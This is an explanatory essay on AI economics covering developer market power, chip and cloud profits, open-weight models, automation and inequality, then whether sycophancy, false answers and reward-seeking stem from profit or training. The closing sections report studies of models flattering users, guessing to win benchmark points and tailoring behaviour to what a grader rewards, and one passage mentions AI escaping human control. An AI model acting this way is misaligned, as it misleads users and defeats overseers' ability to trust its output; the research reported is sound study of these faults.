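Developers used to improve models mainly by training them on more text written by people. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Goldstein and Salib argue that this requires good problems and simulated workplaces more than millions of user conversations. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when one of its models became excessively flattering.

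This is a good answer to the idea that chatbots will follow the path of social networks, and Korinek and Vipra had already conceded much of it. It is a weaker answer to their worry about models that help build their successors. Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of computing and scarce engineers, both of which favour rich companies. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that user data could become important again if models learn physical trades, such as an electrician's, by directing people on the job.

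Lastly, Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power is useful. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on how innovation drives growth. Companies would have little reason to pay for developing a new model if rivals could copy it the day it came out, but a leader whose model could never be copied could stop trying to improve it. Goldstein and Salib think AI may be near the best point between these extremes, because a leader can charge high prices for a few months before followers catch up. Even if AI did turn out to be a natural monopoly, they advise doing "nothing, at least for now". They particularly oppose regulating AI companies like electricity utilities, because officials would have to decide in advance which improvements were worth pursuing.

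Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario for 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds their profit margins to about 1 percent, roughly what American grocers earn. Each company earns $100 billion in profit in a world economy of $672 trillion. They present this as one possibility among many, and they admit that a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain could take the surplus that the AI companies fail to keep.

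### Profits along the supply chain

Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, though they acknowledge in a footnote that both markets look substantially more concentrated than the market for models. The accounts published in the autumn of 2026 suggest that most of the profit is also in chips and cloud computing.

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion and made an operating profit of $77.5 billion, or 67 cents on every dollar of sales, up from 63 cents a year earlier. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the quarter that ended in September and made an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

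Anthropic's loss includes $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without them, the company would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue. Anthropic's own adjusted margin, which also excludes pay in shares, is 15 percent, down from 19 percent in the previous quarter. Even the 15 percent margin is less than a quarter of Nvidia's.

Much of the difference comes from the price of computing. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than half of it on computing and infrastructure. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which costs it significantly more than capacity under long contracts. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with some payments running to 2045.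 In *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) names Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and Broadcom among the suppliers and calculates that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

Cloud companies buy chips from Nvidia and rent computing power to AI developers. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of $11.4 billion on sales of $33 billion, a margin of about 35 percent, although much of that business was unrelated to AI. Cloud companies are also Nvidia's biggest customers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, puts Nvidia's quarterly sales to the largest data-centre operators at $60.1 billion. Google and Amazon avoid paying part of Nvidia's margin by designing some of their own chips. Both have also invested in Anthropic,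 so if it ever earns large rents, these cloud suppliers will receive some of them as shareholders.

Not all of Nvidia's profit is rent. Its investors took risks years ago, and chips would be expensive under any ownership while demand exceeded factory capacity. But the company spent only $9.2 billion on research, sales and administration in the quarter and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through share purchases and dividends. It is unlikely to have needed the whole $77.5 billion to stay in business. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t*, a blog post on competition policy, presents lasting market power in AI as hard to achieve. That describes the model developers fairly well so far, but not Nvidia, whose margin has grown despite several years of attempts by AMD, Google and others to compete.

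Nvidia's position could still weaken. The company expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the next quarter. But for now, competition among developers benefits their suppliers as well as their users. A public laboratory buying the same chips would pay the same margin, unless its government made its own chips or bargained for a better price.

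Low profits at AI developers today do not rule out market power later. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion in November 2026. A profit of 5 percent a year on the lower figure would be $75 billion. Investors are betting on more than thin profit margins, though they may be wrong.

### What the same ability costs over time

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI cut the price per unit of output from its GPT-4 series by 92 percent between March 2023 and November 2024, or about 78 percent a year.

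The model also improved in that time, so the price of the same quality fell further. Korinek and Vipra report scores from a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. If one model's score is Δ points above another's, it should win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

The original GPT-4 scored 1186, and OpenAI's best model in November 2024 scored 1340. The 154-point difference means people would prefer the newer model's answer about 71 percent of the time.

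In a later example from Goldstein and Salib, OpenAI charged $10 for its o3 model to read a million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), then $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025. They date the first price to January 2025, but OpenAI released o3 at that price in April and cut it to $2 in June, before GPT-5 came out.

Profit margins are better evidence of strong competition than falling prices, because a monopolist whose costs collapse will usually cut its prices too. Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of answering queries, which is what fierce competition between close substitutes should produce.

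In 2026, competition was still pushing prices down, but customers were spending more. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That was 5 percent of its second-quarter revenue, but its total revenue still rose by 47 percent. Customers can get last year's abilities for much less, but many keep buying the newest model.

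### Chinese models that anyone can run

Since customers can run a copy of an open-weight model themselves, the most a leader can charge for its own model is

value of the leader's model − value of the free model + cost of running the free model.

Suppose an insurer saves $10 on each claim with a leading model and $8 with a free open model that costs $1 to run. The open model leaves the insurer $7 better off, so the leading model's developer can charge at most $3 per claim. If a better open model saves $9.50, that limit falls to $1.50. But if the open model can't handle complicated claims, the developer can charge up to the full $10 for those. Open models therefore hold down the price of AI for routine work much more than for the hardest work AI can do.

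In late 2026 the best open-weight models came from China and were some months behind the leading American ones. Goldstein and Salib estimate the usual lag at about six months. The leaders' rapidly growing revenue suggests that a six-month lead is worth a lot to many customers. Some governments and banks may also refuse a Chinese model at any price, even though they could run a downloaded copy without sending data to China.

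The companies that pay for these models often make their money elsewhere. Alibaba funds its Qwen models from its much larger online shopping and cloud computing business. Korinek and Vipra list Alibaba and Tencent among the investors in Moonshot, another Chinese developer. The hedge fund High-Flyer set up DeepSeek and financed its early models. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, had similar reasons for giving away its Llama models. It earned its money from advertising, so free models did not undercut its main business, and it had started too late to compete with the leaders on quality.

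Goldstein and Salib's argument that followers will keep prices down indefinitely therefore depends on these companies continuing to give models away. Alibaba, for example, could keep its next model to itself. Chinese developers may also find it harder to keep up if they cannot buy the best chips. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to want free open-weight models to succeed, because everyone who runs one needs processors. In November 2026 it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers download such models. These models can reduce the rent that Anthropic and OpenAI collect while increasing Nvidia's.

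## What happens to inequality if AI can replace most labour

Competition can limit how much of the gains from AI Nvidia or Anthropic keeps, but income could still shift from workers to the owners of machines, whichever companies make them. How much shifts depends mostly on how easily machines can replace workers.

Economists measure how easily firms can replace workers with equipment using the elasticity of substitution. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, imagines wages rising by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment. The elasticity is 2 if firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, and 0.5 if they use only 5 percent more.

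### How more machines change capital's share

The standard tool here is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. For output Y, capital K and labour L,

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity is σ, and a is the weight on capital, a number between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, each machine and each worker earns what one more of them would add to output. The owners of capital then receive

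capital share = ak^ρ / (ak^ρ + 1 − a),

where k is capital per worker.

Take a weight of 0.3 and start with k = 1, so the capital share is 30 percent. Now let capital per worker rise sixteenfold. If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1 and k^ρ is 1/16, and the capital share drops to about 3 percent. If the elasticity is 2, ρ is ½ and k^ρ is 4, and the share climbs to 1.2/1.9, or about 63 percent. The other results follow from the same function:

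| Elasticity | Capital share | Output per worker | Pay per worker | Capital owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 0.12 times |
| 1 | 30% | 2.3 times | 2.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 2 | 63% | 3.6 times | 1.9 times | 7.6 times |

Pay nearly doubles at both 0.5 and 2, so workers' pay alone does not distinguish the two economies, but the owners' return on each machine does. At 0.5, machines pile up with nobody to run them and each earns less than 1 percent of what it used to, while at 2 each still earns almost half.

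More capital always raises pay in this simple function, but not in every model. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) treats AI separately from ordinary equipment and finds that more AI lowers labour's share once the elasticity exceeds 1, but lowers wages only once it exceeds about 3.

Robert Solow's original growth model used an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of exactly 1. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that this fixed the share of income going to each, so no invention could benefit capital at labour's expense. Economists adopted a more flexible function to remove that restriction.

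### Why Piketty was probably wrong about the past

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or an heir's overspending interrupts it. The rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

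The economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel accept in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that the rich accumulate capital faster, but deny that this made incomes ever more unequal in the past. Extra capital is less useful without extra workers to use it, just as a third hammer is little use to someone with two hands. As the rich add capital, they therefore lower the return on everybody's capital and raise wages, as in the first row of the table.

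Most of the evidence suggests that capital has not easily replaced labour so far. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found this to be true at least in the United States. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. If machines had been able to replace workers all along, capital could have kept growing by itself, and each better machine would have permanently raised the growth rate. Instead, the leading economies have grown at a fairly steady rate for centuries.

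Piketty's evidence for a high elasticity came from Britain and France. In the mid-twentieth century, both had less capital relative to output than before or since, and capital's share of income also dipped. If the elasticity were low, scarcer capital should have earned a larger share. Trammell and Patel suggest that the wars destroyed equipment but left the skills to use it, so rebuilding did not push returns down much. They add that governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and that the pattern may reverse if one leaves out housing and corrects for depreciation and prices. These explanations are plausible but were made after the fact, and the thousands of direct estimates of the elasticity are better evidence, although they come from economies where machines still needed people.

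### Why full automation could make him right

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that capital is abundant and machines could provide every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, perhaps for high wages. But robots could run and build other robots, so an extra machine would no longer need a worker to operate it. They expect capital's share of income to approach 100 percent.

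If powerful AI still left people necessary for some important goods, demand for their work would soar, and Trammell and Patel think labour's share could even rise. Their forecast therefore depends on AI replacing people in that remaining work too, not just on the recent fall in labour's share continuing.

Albrecht objects that an elasticity above 1 makes capital's share rise but doesn't by itself take it to 100 percent. Investors stop adding machines when the return no longer covers depreciation plus what savers require for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year, mostly because better hardware comes out, and savers want 3 percent, then the next machine must earn 33 percent a year, however many already exist. In the example with an elasticity of 2, the return never falls below three tenths of its starting level, so it would have to start above 110 percent for accumulation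 to continue indefinitely. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 percent.

Trammell and Patel themselves report that AI chips depreciate by about 30 percent a year. They assume, without deriving it, that interest rates under full automation would be many times higher than 5 percent, which might be enough. Albrecht seems right that the extreme outcome needs more than easy substitution. But even a capital share of 80 percent would be at least twice the 20 to 40 percent that has been usual in rich countries.

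Full automation may also be a long way off, or never come. Trammell and Patel cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast was a 25 percent chance that machines could do all human work by 2058, with a median date just after 2100. The forecast does not account for the rapid progress since the survey. Trammell and Patel do not forecast a date themselves.

### Would people still pay for people?

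Some services might keep their value because a person provides them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas, now Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, calls these the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and the arts. Imas's argument starts with farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 percent now. Machines made food cheap, but people could only eat so much, so they spent the savings on other things, increasingly services.

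If AI makes most goods cheap, Imas expects spending to shift again to whatever people want more of as they get richer. In an experiment Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy rather than one of many raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent and that of an AI-made print by 21 percent. Imas concludes that labour's share may fall but will stay substantial.

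Trammell examines the same possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and begins by making the case for it as strong as possible. Suppose people's satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human services L is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Labour's share of spending can rise as machine-made goods become abundant, even if machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as people can and nobody needs human services to live well. In a simple model, the amount of labour, L, is fixed at 1 while the quantity of machine-made goods, K, grows. Prices depend on the value of one more unit, so spending on machine-made goods is proportional to K × 10e^(−K). Labour receives 9 percent of spending at K = 1, 52 percent at K = 5 and about 99 percent at K = 10, because by then people have so many machine-made goods that another is worth almost nothing.

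Trammell doubts that people will get enough goods and spend the rest of their money on human services, mainly because people invent new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that everyone would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest on singers. Instead people invented cars and smartphones. Human company also takes time, and people give up more by going to a concert when the entertainment at home is very good. Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches and patented products, and their owners will compete with workers for people's money.

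Imas and Trammell both cite Joachim Hubmer's study of American spending. It found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, as Imas would expect, but that labour's share of income still fell because new technology made capital more useful, as Trammell would expect. In a June 2026 discussion with Patel, Imas accepted that labour's share would go to zero if machines supplied new kinds of goods fast enough, but said nobody has the demand data to tell whether they will.

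The art experiment cannot settle this, because a premium on one print is weak evidence of how households would spend their whole budgets. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American GDP. Nursing and teaching are far larger, so the answer depends heavily on how far people pay nurses for their company rather than for skills that a robot might match.

### From capital's share to a Gini coefficient

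A high capital share would not make people unequal if everyone owned the same amount of capital. For a similar reason, Krugman (2026) warns in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* against treating workers and capitalists as two uniform classes.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally people share something. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. It equals half the average gap between two randomly chosen people, divided by the average amount. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini for income before redistribution at 0.42, so the average gap between two people's incomes is 84 percent of the average income. For wealth they give 0.75, revised from an earlier figure of 0.83 that came from a UBS report that has since gone offline.

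If all income came from capital, and all capital earned the same return, the income Gini would rise to match the wealth Gini, about 0.75. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Trammell and Patel think the result would be worse than that, because poorer people tend to own capital that would benefit less from AI. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which contribute nothing to making chips or robots. Shares in companies should do much better, but the richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of publicly traded shares and the poorer half own 1 percent. The Gini for public shares would be 0.90 even if everyone within each wealth group held the same amount, and the true figure is higher because holdings within the top 1 percent are very unequal.

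### Saving, private markets and spendthrift heirs

If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a high level, which Trammell and Patel illustrate with a Gini of 0.95. But suppose two families each own $1 million and earn 20 percent a year. The first reinvests 90 percent of its income and the second reinvests 50 percent. Their fortunes grow by 18 and 10 percent a year, and after 30 years the first family is about eight times as rich. In today's economy, the second family could catch up by working, and the first family's saving would push wages up slightly. If labour were no longer needed, the second family would earn little by working, and the first family's saving would do little to raise wages.

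Large investors may also earn higher returns than small ones. New companies often grow fastest while they are private and only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise to the growing value of secret technology, which small investors cannot assess. Some of the gains from this growth now go to founders who started with little money, but if AI did the founders' work, investors could keep those gains too.

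Private markets look like the weakest part of the argument. In the June discussion, Trammell said that investing in the whole economy was already not that hard, and he expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public before long. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on Astral Codex Ten, discusses a milder version in which everyone has equally good AI advisers and earns the same return. The gap between rich and poor would then stay the same instead of growing.

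Large fortunes have usually shrunk because heirs squandered them, foundations spent them or families divided them. Alexander notes that if every parent has four children, each grandchild inherits a sixteenth of the fortune. But if a generation lasts 30 years, each heir is still richer than the founder if the fortune grows by more than about 4.7 percent a year. Trammell and Patel also expect families to use trusts more often to stop heirs from spending the money quickly.

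*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy in which some households persistently earn higher returns than others. Without redistribution, the wealth Gini still settled at about 0.63 instead of climbing towards 1, because poorer newcomers replaced households that died out and because wage earners kept buying shares. Full automation would threaten wage earners' ability to buy shares, and much longer lives would slow the replacement of households.

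Imas answered that rich industrialists have tended to spend their money eventually, often on things such as libraries, because they wanted admiration. Trammell replied that a few exceptions are enough, because those who never tire of accumulating save the most and so end up owning most of the wealth. Their preferences then determine what the economy produces. This holds if their property stays safe for long enough.

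### What this means for the ownership argument

Trammell and Patel's mechanism works even in competitive markets where no company earns economic rent and every firm sincerely wants to help its customers. If a charity developed the AI and sold it at cost, the owners of the robots, power stations and factories that used it would still collect nearly all the income. Even without such a charity, Trammell and Patel expect most of the profits to go to these owners rather than to the developers, as happened with earlier inventions.

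Changing only the developer, as in the counterfactual test, therefore leaves the concentration in place, though changing who owns capital in general might not. This weakens the case of critics who blame the AI companies' greed and supports those who, like Marx, blame the private ownership of machinery. Trammell and Patel propose a global progressive tax on capital, which would likewise apply to all large fortunes.

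Non-profit ownership would not necessarily spread control either. American foundations must spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year. A foundation that earned 20 percent and spent 5 would grow by 15 percent a year, and Trammell and Patel expect slow-spending foundations to receive a growing share of the world's income. A few boards of trustees could then control a great deal of wealth, even though no shareholder would get rich.

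### Why poor countries might stop catching up

Over the past 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. They have many workers who lack good equipment, so importing machines and know-how makes those workers much more productive. A robot factory gains nothing from being near underused workers. Trammell and Patel, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, conclude that countries' incomes would stay roughly in proportion to their starting capital per person.

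Natural resources would help only some countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the region's oil, but natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income. Foreigners also own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Imas's relational sector is less promising for poor countries, because it depends on rising local incomes. Many developing economies grew by making standard goods for rich countries, and Imas worries that automation will take that business away.

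Rich countries that import AI could also fall behind. Wossnig simulates a country like Britain that pays foreign AI owners licence fees worth about an eighth of its output. The owners use the money to buy the country's assets and eventually hold about 70 percent of its capital. This shift in ownership, unlike the concentration that Trammell and Patel describe, depends on AI owners charging more than a competitive price, so cheap open-weight models would reduce it.

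In the June discussion, Imas pointed out that open models could give Nigeria the same abilities as the leaders within months, and that mobile banking spread further there than in Germany. Trammell advised poor countries to start buying shares in the global economy now, since even small savings would grow quickly if returns were high. Countries with hardly any savings, however, can buy very few shares.

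### Will property claims survive?

All of this assumes that people keep control of AI and that courts keep enforcing today's property rights. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson finds that combination implausible. He thinks AI this capable is more likely to escape human control, and he expects ideas about property to change considerably if abundance does arrive. Trammell and Patel mostly set loss of control aside because they wanted to work out what Piketty's model implies for an automated economy.

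Thompson also asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if they met everyone's material needs. But someone with no wages and no capital could not buy even very cheap goods, and would depend on gifts or the state. Alexander thinks the state would quite likely step in, because voters who tolerate billionaires for the sake of growth may be less willing to tolerate them once they are immortal and no longer work.

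That requires voters to keep their power after the economy no longer depends on their work, and Matthew Butterick doubts they would. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, which may remain widespread. They compare the problem to physical fitness, which used to come from work and now takes deliberate exercise. But keeping political power, unlike exercising, depends on other people's cooperation, since officials, soldiers and perhaps the AI systems themselves must comply with election results.

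## Flattery, false answers and reward-seeking: profit motive or training method

Critics often blame commercial pressure when models flatter people, confidently state falsehoods or cheat on tasks to get a better score. Non-profits and public institutions now train models much as companies do, so researchers can check whether the same faults appear in their models too.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. The result is called a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant. Developers usually start post-training with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers using people's ratings or a program that checks the work.

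### How ratings reward agreement

To train on human preferences, developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The developers use these choices to train a preference model that predicts which answer a person would pick, and its predictions serve as the score. If raters favour answers that agree with the user, training makes agreement more common.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in data that Anthropic had used. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and then tested which features predicted the answer people preferred. Agreement was consistently among the best predictors, although raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than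 about 6 percentage points.

The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 had a similar bias. When a user stated a misconception, the model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. The flattering answer usually scored lower than a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45 percent of the time. Crowd workers also sometimes chose the flattering answer, even though the mistaken belief was not their own.

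The same ratings would bias a university's model, as with the tutoring chatbot. But ratings can't be the only cause, because Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then made some forms of sycophancy worse, but not others.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

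According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later described this as "the wrong call". It began restoring the previous version on 28 April, three days after the rollout ended.

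Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably have pushed any developer's model toward flattery. The owner's incentives could have mattered more in the decision to release the model, when OpenAI gave more weight to evidence that users liked it than to testers' doubts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account mentions revenue, but OpenAI wrote both, so they are poor evidence on whether money influenced the decision. The quick reversal supports the case for markets, since a company with that many customers had good reason to respond to their complaints.

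### Why people come back to a flatterer

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models took the poster's side in 51 percent of cases.

In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model felt about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in two experiments where people only imagined the conflict. These are intentions people reported straight after a chat, and they may not last.

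Participants also trusted the flattering models more and were more inclined to use them again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have "perverse incentives" to leave sycophancy in place, because it keeps people engaged. This is good evidence that a company could profit from sycophancy, but weaker evidence that the profit motive causes it, because the study had no non-profit models to compare with the 11 made by companies.

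### Company and non-profit models compared

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compares models from three companies, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, with models from the non-profit Allen Institute. The researchers asked the models multiple-choice questions and then had the user object.

Counting changed answers can be misleading, because a model may keep its answer only because it was very sure to begin with. Yao and colleagues therefore measured a model's lead, the logarithm of how much more probability it gave to its own answer than to the one the user suggested. The suggestion reduces that lead by an amount they call the push, and the model can switch to the suggested answer only if

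push ≥ lead.

Suppose one model assigns a probability of 88 percent to its answer and 12 percent to the wrong one, a lead of about 2 in log-odds. If pressure from the user shifts the log-odds by 3 toward the wrong answer, the model changes its answer. Another model assigns 99.3 percent to its answer, a lead of about 5, so the same shift doesn't change it. The second model looks more resistant, although the user influenced both equally.

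To allow for this, the researchers grouped questions by how firmly each model held its answer. The table covers the fifth of correct answers that each model held most firmly and gives the share that the model dropped when the user replied "I think the answer is" and named a wrong option.

| Model | Developer | Firmest correct answers dropped |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | Allen Institute (non-profit) | All |
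| Llama-3.1 Instruct | Meta | Nearly all |
| Mistral Instruct | Mistral | Nearly all |
| Tülu-3 | Allen Institute (non-profit) | Between a third and three quarters, depending on the training stage |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | Alibaba | About a quarter |

The model that did worst, OLMo-2, came from a non-profit, the Allen Institute, while a company made the one that did best. The most useful comparison is between the Allen Institute's Tülu-3 and Meta's Llama-3.1 Instruct, because both started from the same Llama base model. Tülu-3 did better, so the Allen Institute's non-profit status can't explain both results. The details of post-training seem to matter more. When the user objected without naming another answer, training on preferences made Tülu-3 give in less often, while OLMo-2 got worse at every stage.

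Publicly built models are sycophantic too. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 open models through training, including Apertus from the Swiss public institutions. In one of their tests, a user describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict, for instance that this was wrong, and the user then says they are fairly confident it was acceptable. Huang and Cai measured how much more often the model reversed its verdict after such a reply than after a neutral remark.

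For the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, the difference was 10 percentage points before post-training, 27 after supervised fine-tuning and 30 in the released model. In the Allen Institute's OLMo-3, the difference grew earlier, rising from 24 to 59 points late in pretraining, soon after the developers added text containing instructions and answers.

The two studies disagree about where the behaviour starts. Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly keep their own answers when a user merely objects, while Huang and Cai found that most base models already give way. The results may differ because Huang and Cai's models were defending verdicts that the researchers had written for them. Studies also often measure different things and call them all sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, counted five main definitions in the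 literature.

Developers with no shareholders also produce sycophantic models, so sycophancy does not require a profit motive. The profit motive could still make it worse. Yao and colleagues compared small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and did not test what happens when a developer trains on feedback from hundreds of millions of users, as OpenAI did.

### Why models guess

Profit has even less to do with the origin of false answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining produces errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their argument compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test that mixes equal numbers of true statements and random false ones. If a base model's probabilities can't separate the two, the model will also produce false statements of its own:

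error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ.

Here δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is about half a percentage point. If the model misclassifies 15 percent of birthday statements and δ is close to zero, it will get at least 29 percent of birthdays wrong when it generates answers.

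The misclassification rate is high for facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so a model can only know it from having seen it. The share of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many never appeared. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

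*Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of this theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, counted any statement outside the distribution of training documents as a hallucination, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating even if it stated a truth that Wikipedia lacked. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors, which makes it more relevant to the common complaint that models say false things. In both versions the result depends on the data and the training objective, so it would be the same whether a company or a ministry trained the model.

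Developers don't have to release a base model, however. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that answers a fixed list of questions and replies "I don't know" to the rest. They think assistants keep guessing because the usual tests reward it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is

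p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

which beats the zero for "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and has a 25 percent chance of guessing each of the others. By guessing it scores 70 on average. An honest model that knows just as much scores 60 and ranks lower, even though it never misleads anyone.

The proposed remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. The expected score of a guess is then

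p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs one point, so the guessing model gains 10 points from its lucky guesses, loses 30 from the others and ends with 40, against 60 for the honest one. Some of India's national entrance exams already deduct marks in this way.

Both companies and academics have made benchmarks that score this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Of those nine, Google researchers made IFEval, academics at Princeton led the work on SWE-bench, and academics at Berkeley made MATH. The exception is WildBench, from the Allen Institute, but under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

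Public developers compete on the same tests. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares its models' scores on GPQA and IFEval, two of the nine tests, with those of company models. The new 8-billion-parameter model beat its predecessor on every benchmark reported except GPQA and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

The explanation of why guessing persists is less certain than the mathematics. Kalai and colleagues do not test whether changing the benchmarks would make a developer's model guess less. Three of the four work at OpenAI, which could change how it scores its own training without waiting for anyone else. It may hesitate because customers might leave a chatbot that often says it doesn't know. But a law firm or a hospital would probably pay more for one that admits ignorance, so the effect of the profit motive is harder to judge here than with flattery.

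### Reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can produce a subtler fault. An automated process, the grader, scores the model's answers, and training strengthens whatever the grader rewards, even if the developers wanted something else. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it has learned about how the grader scores answers. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act identically, so training cannot favour the well-behaved one.

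Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first set, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The second set reverses the preferences. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

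gap = (rate of a style when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the grader prefers the opposite).

A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the users would have a negative gap.

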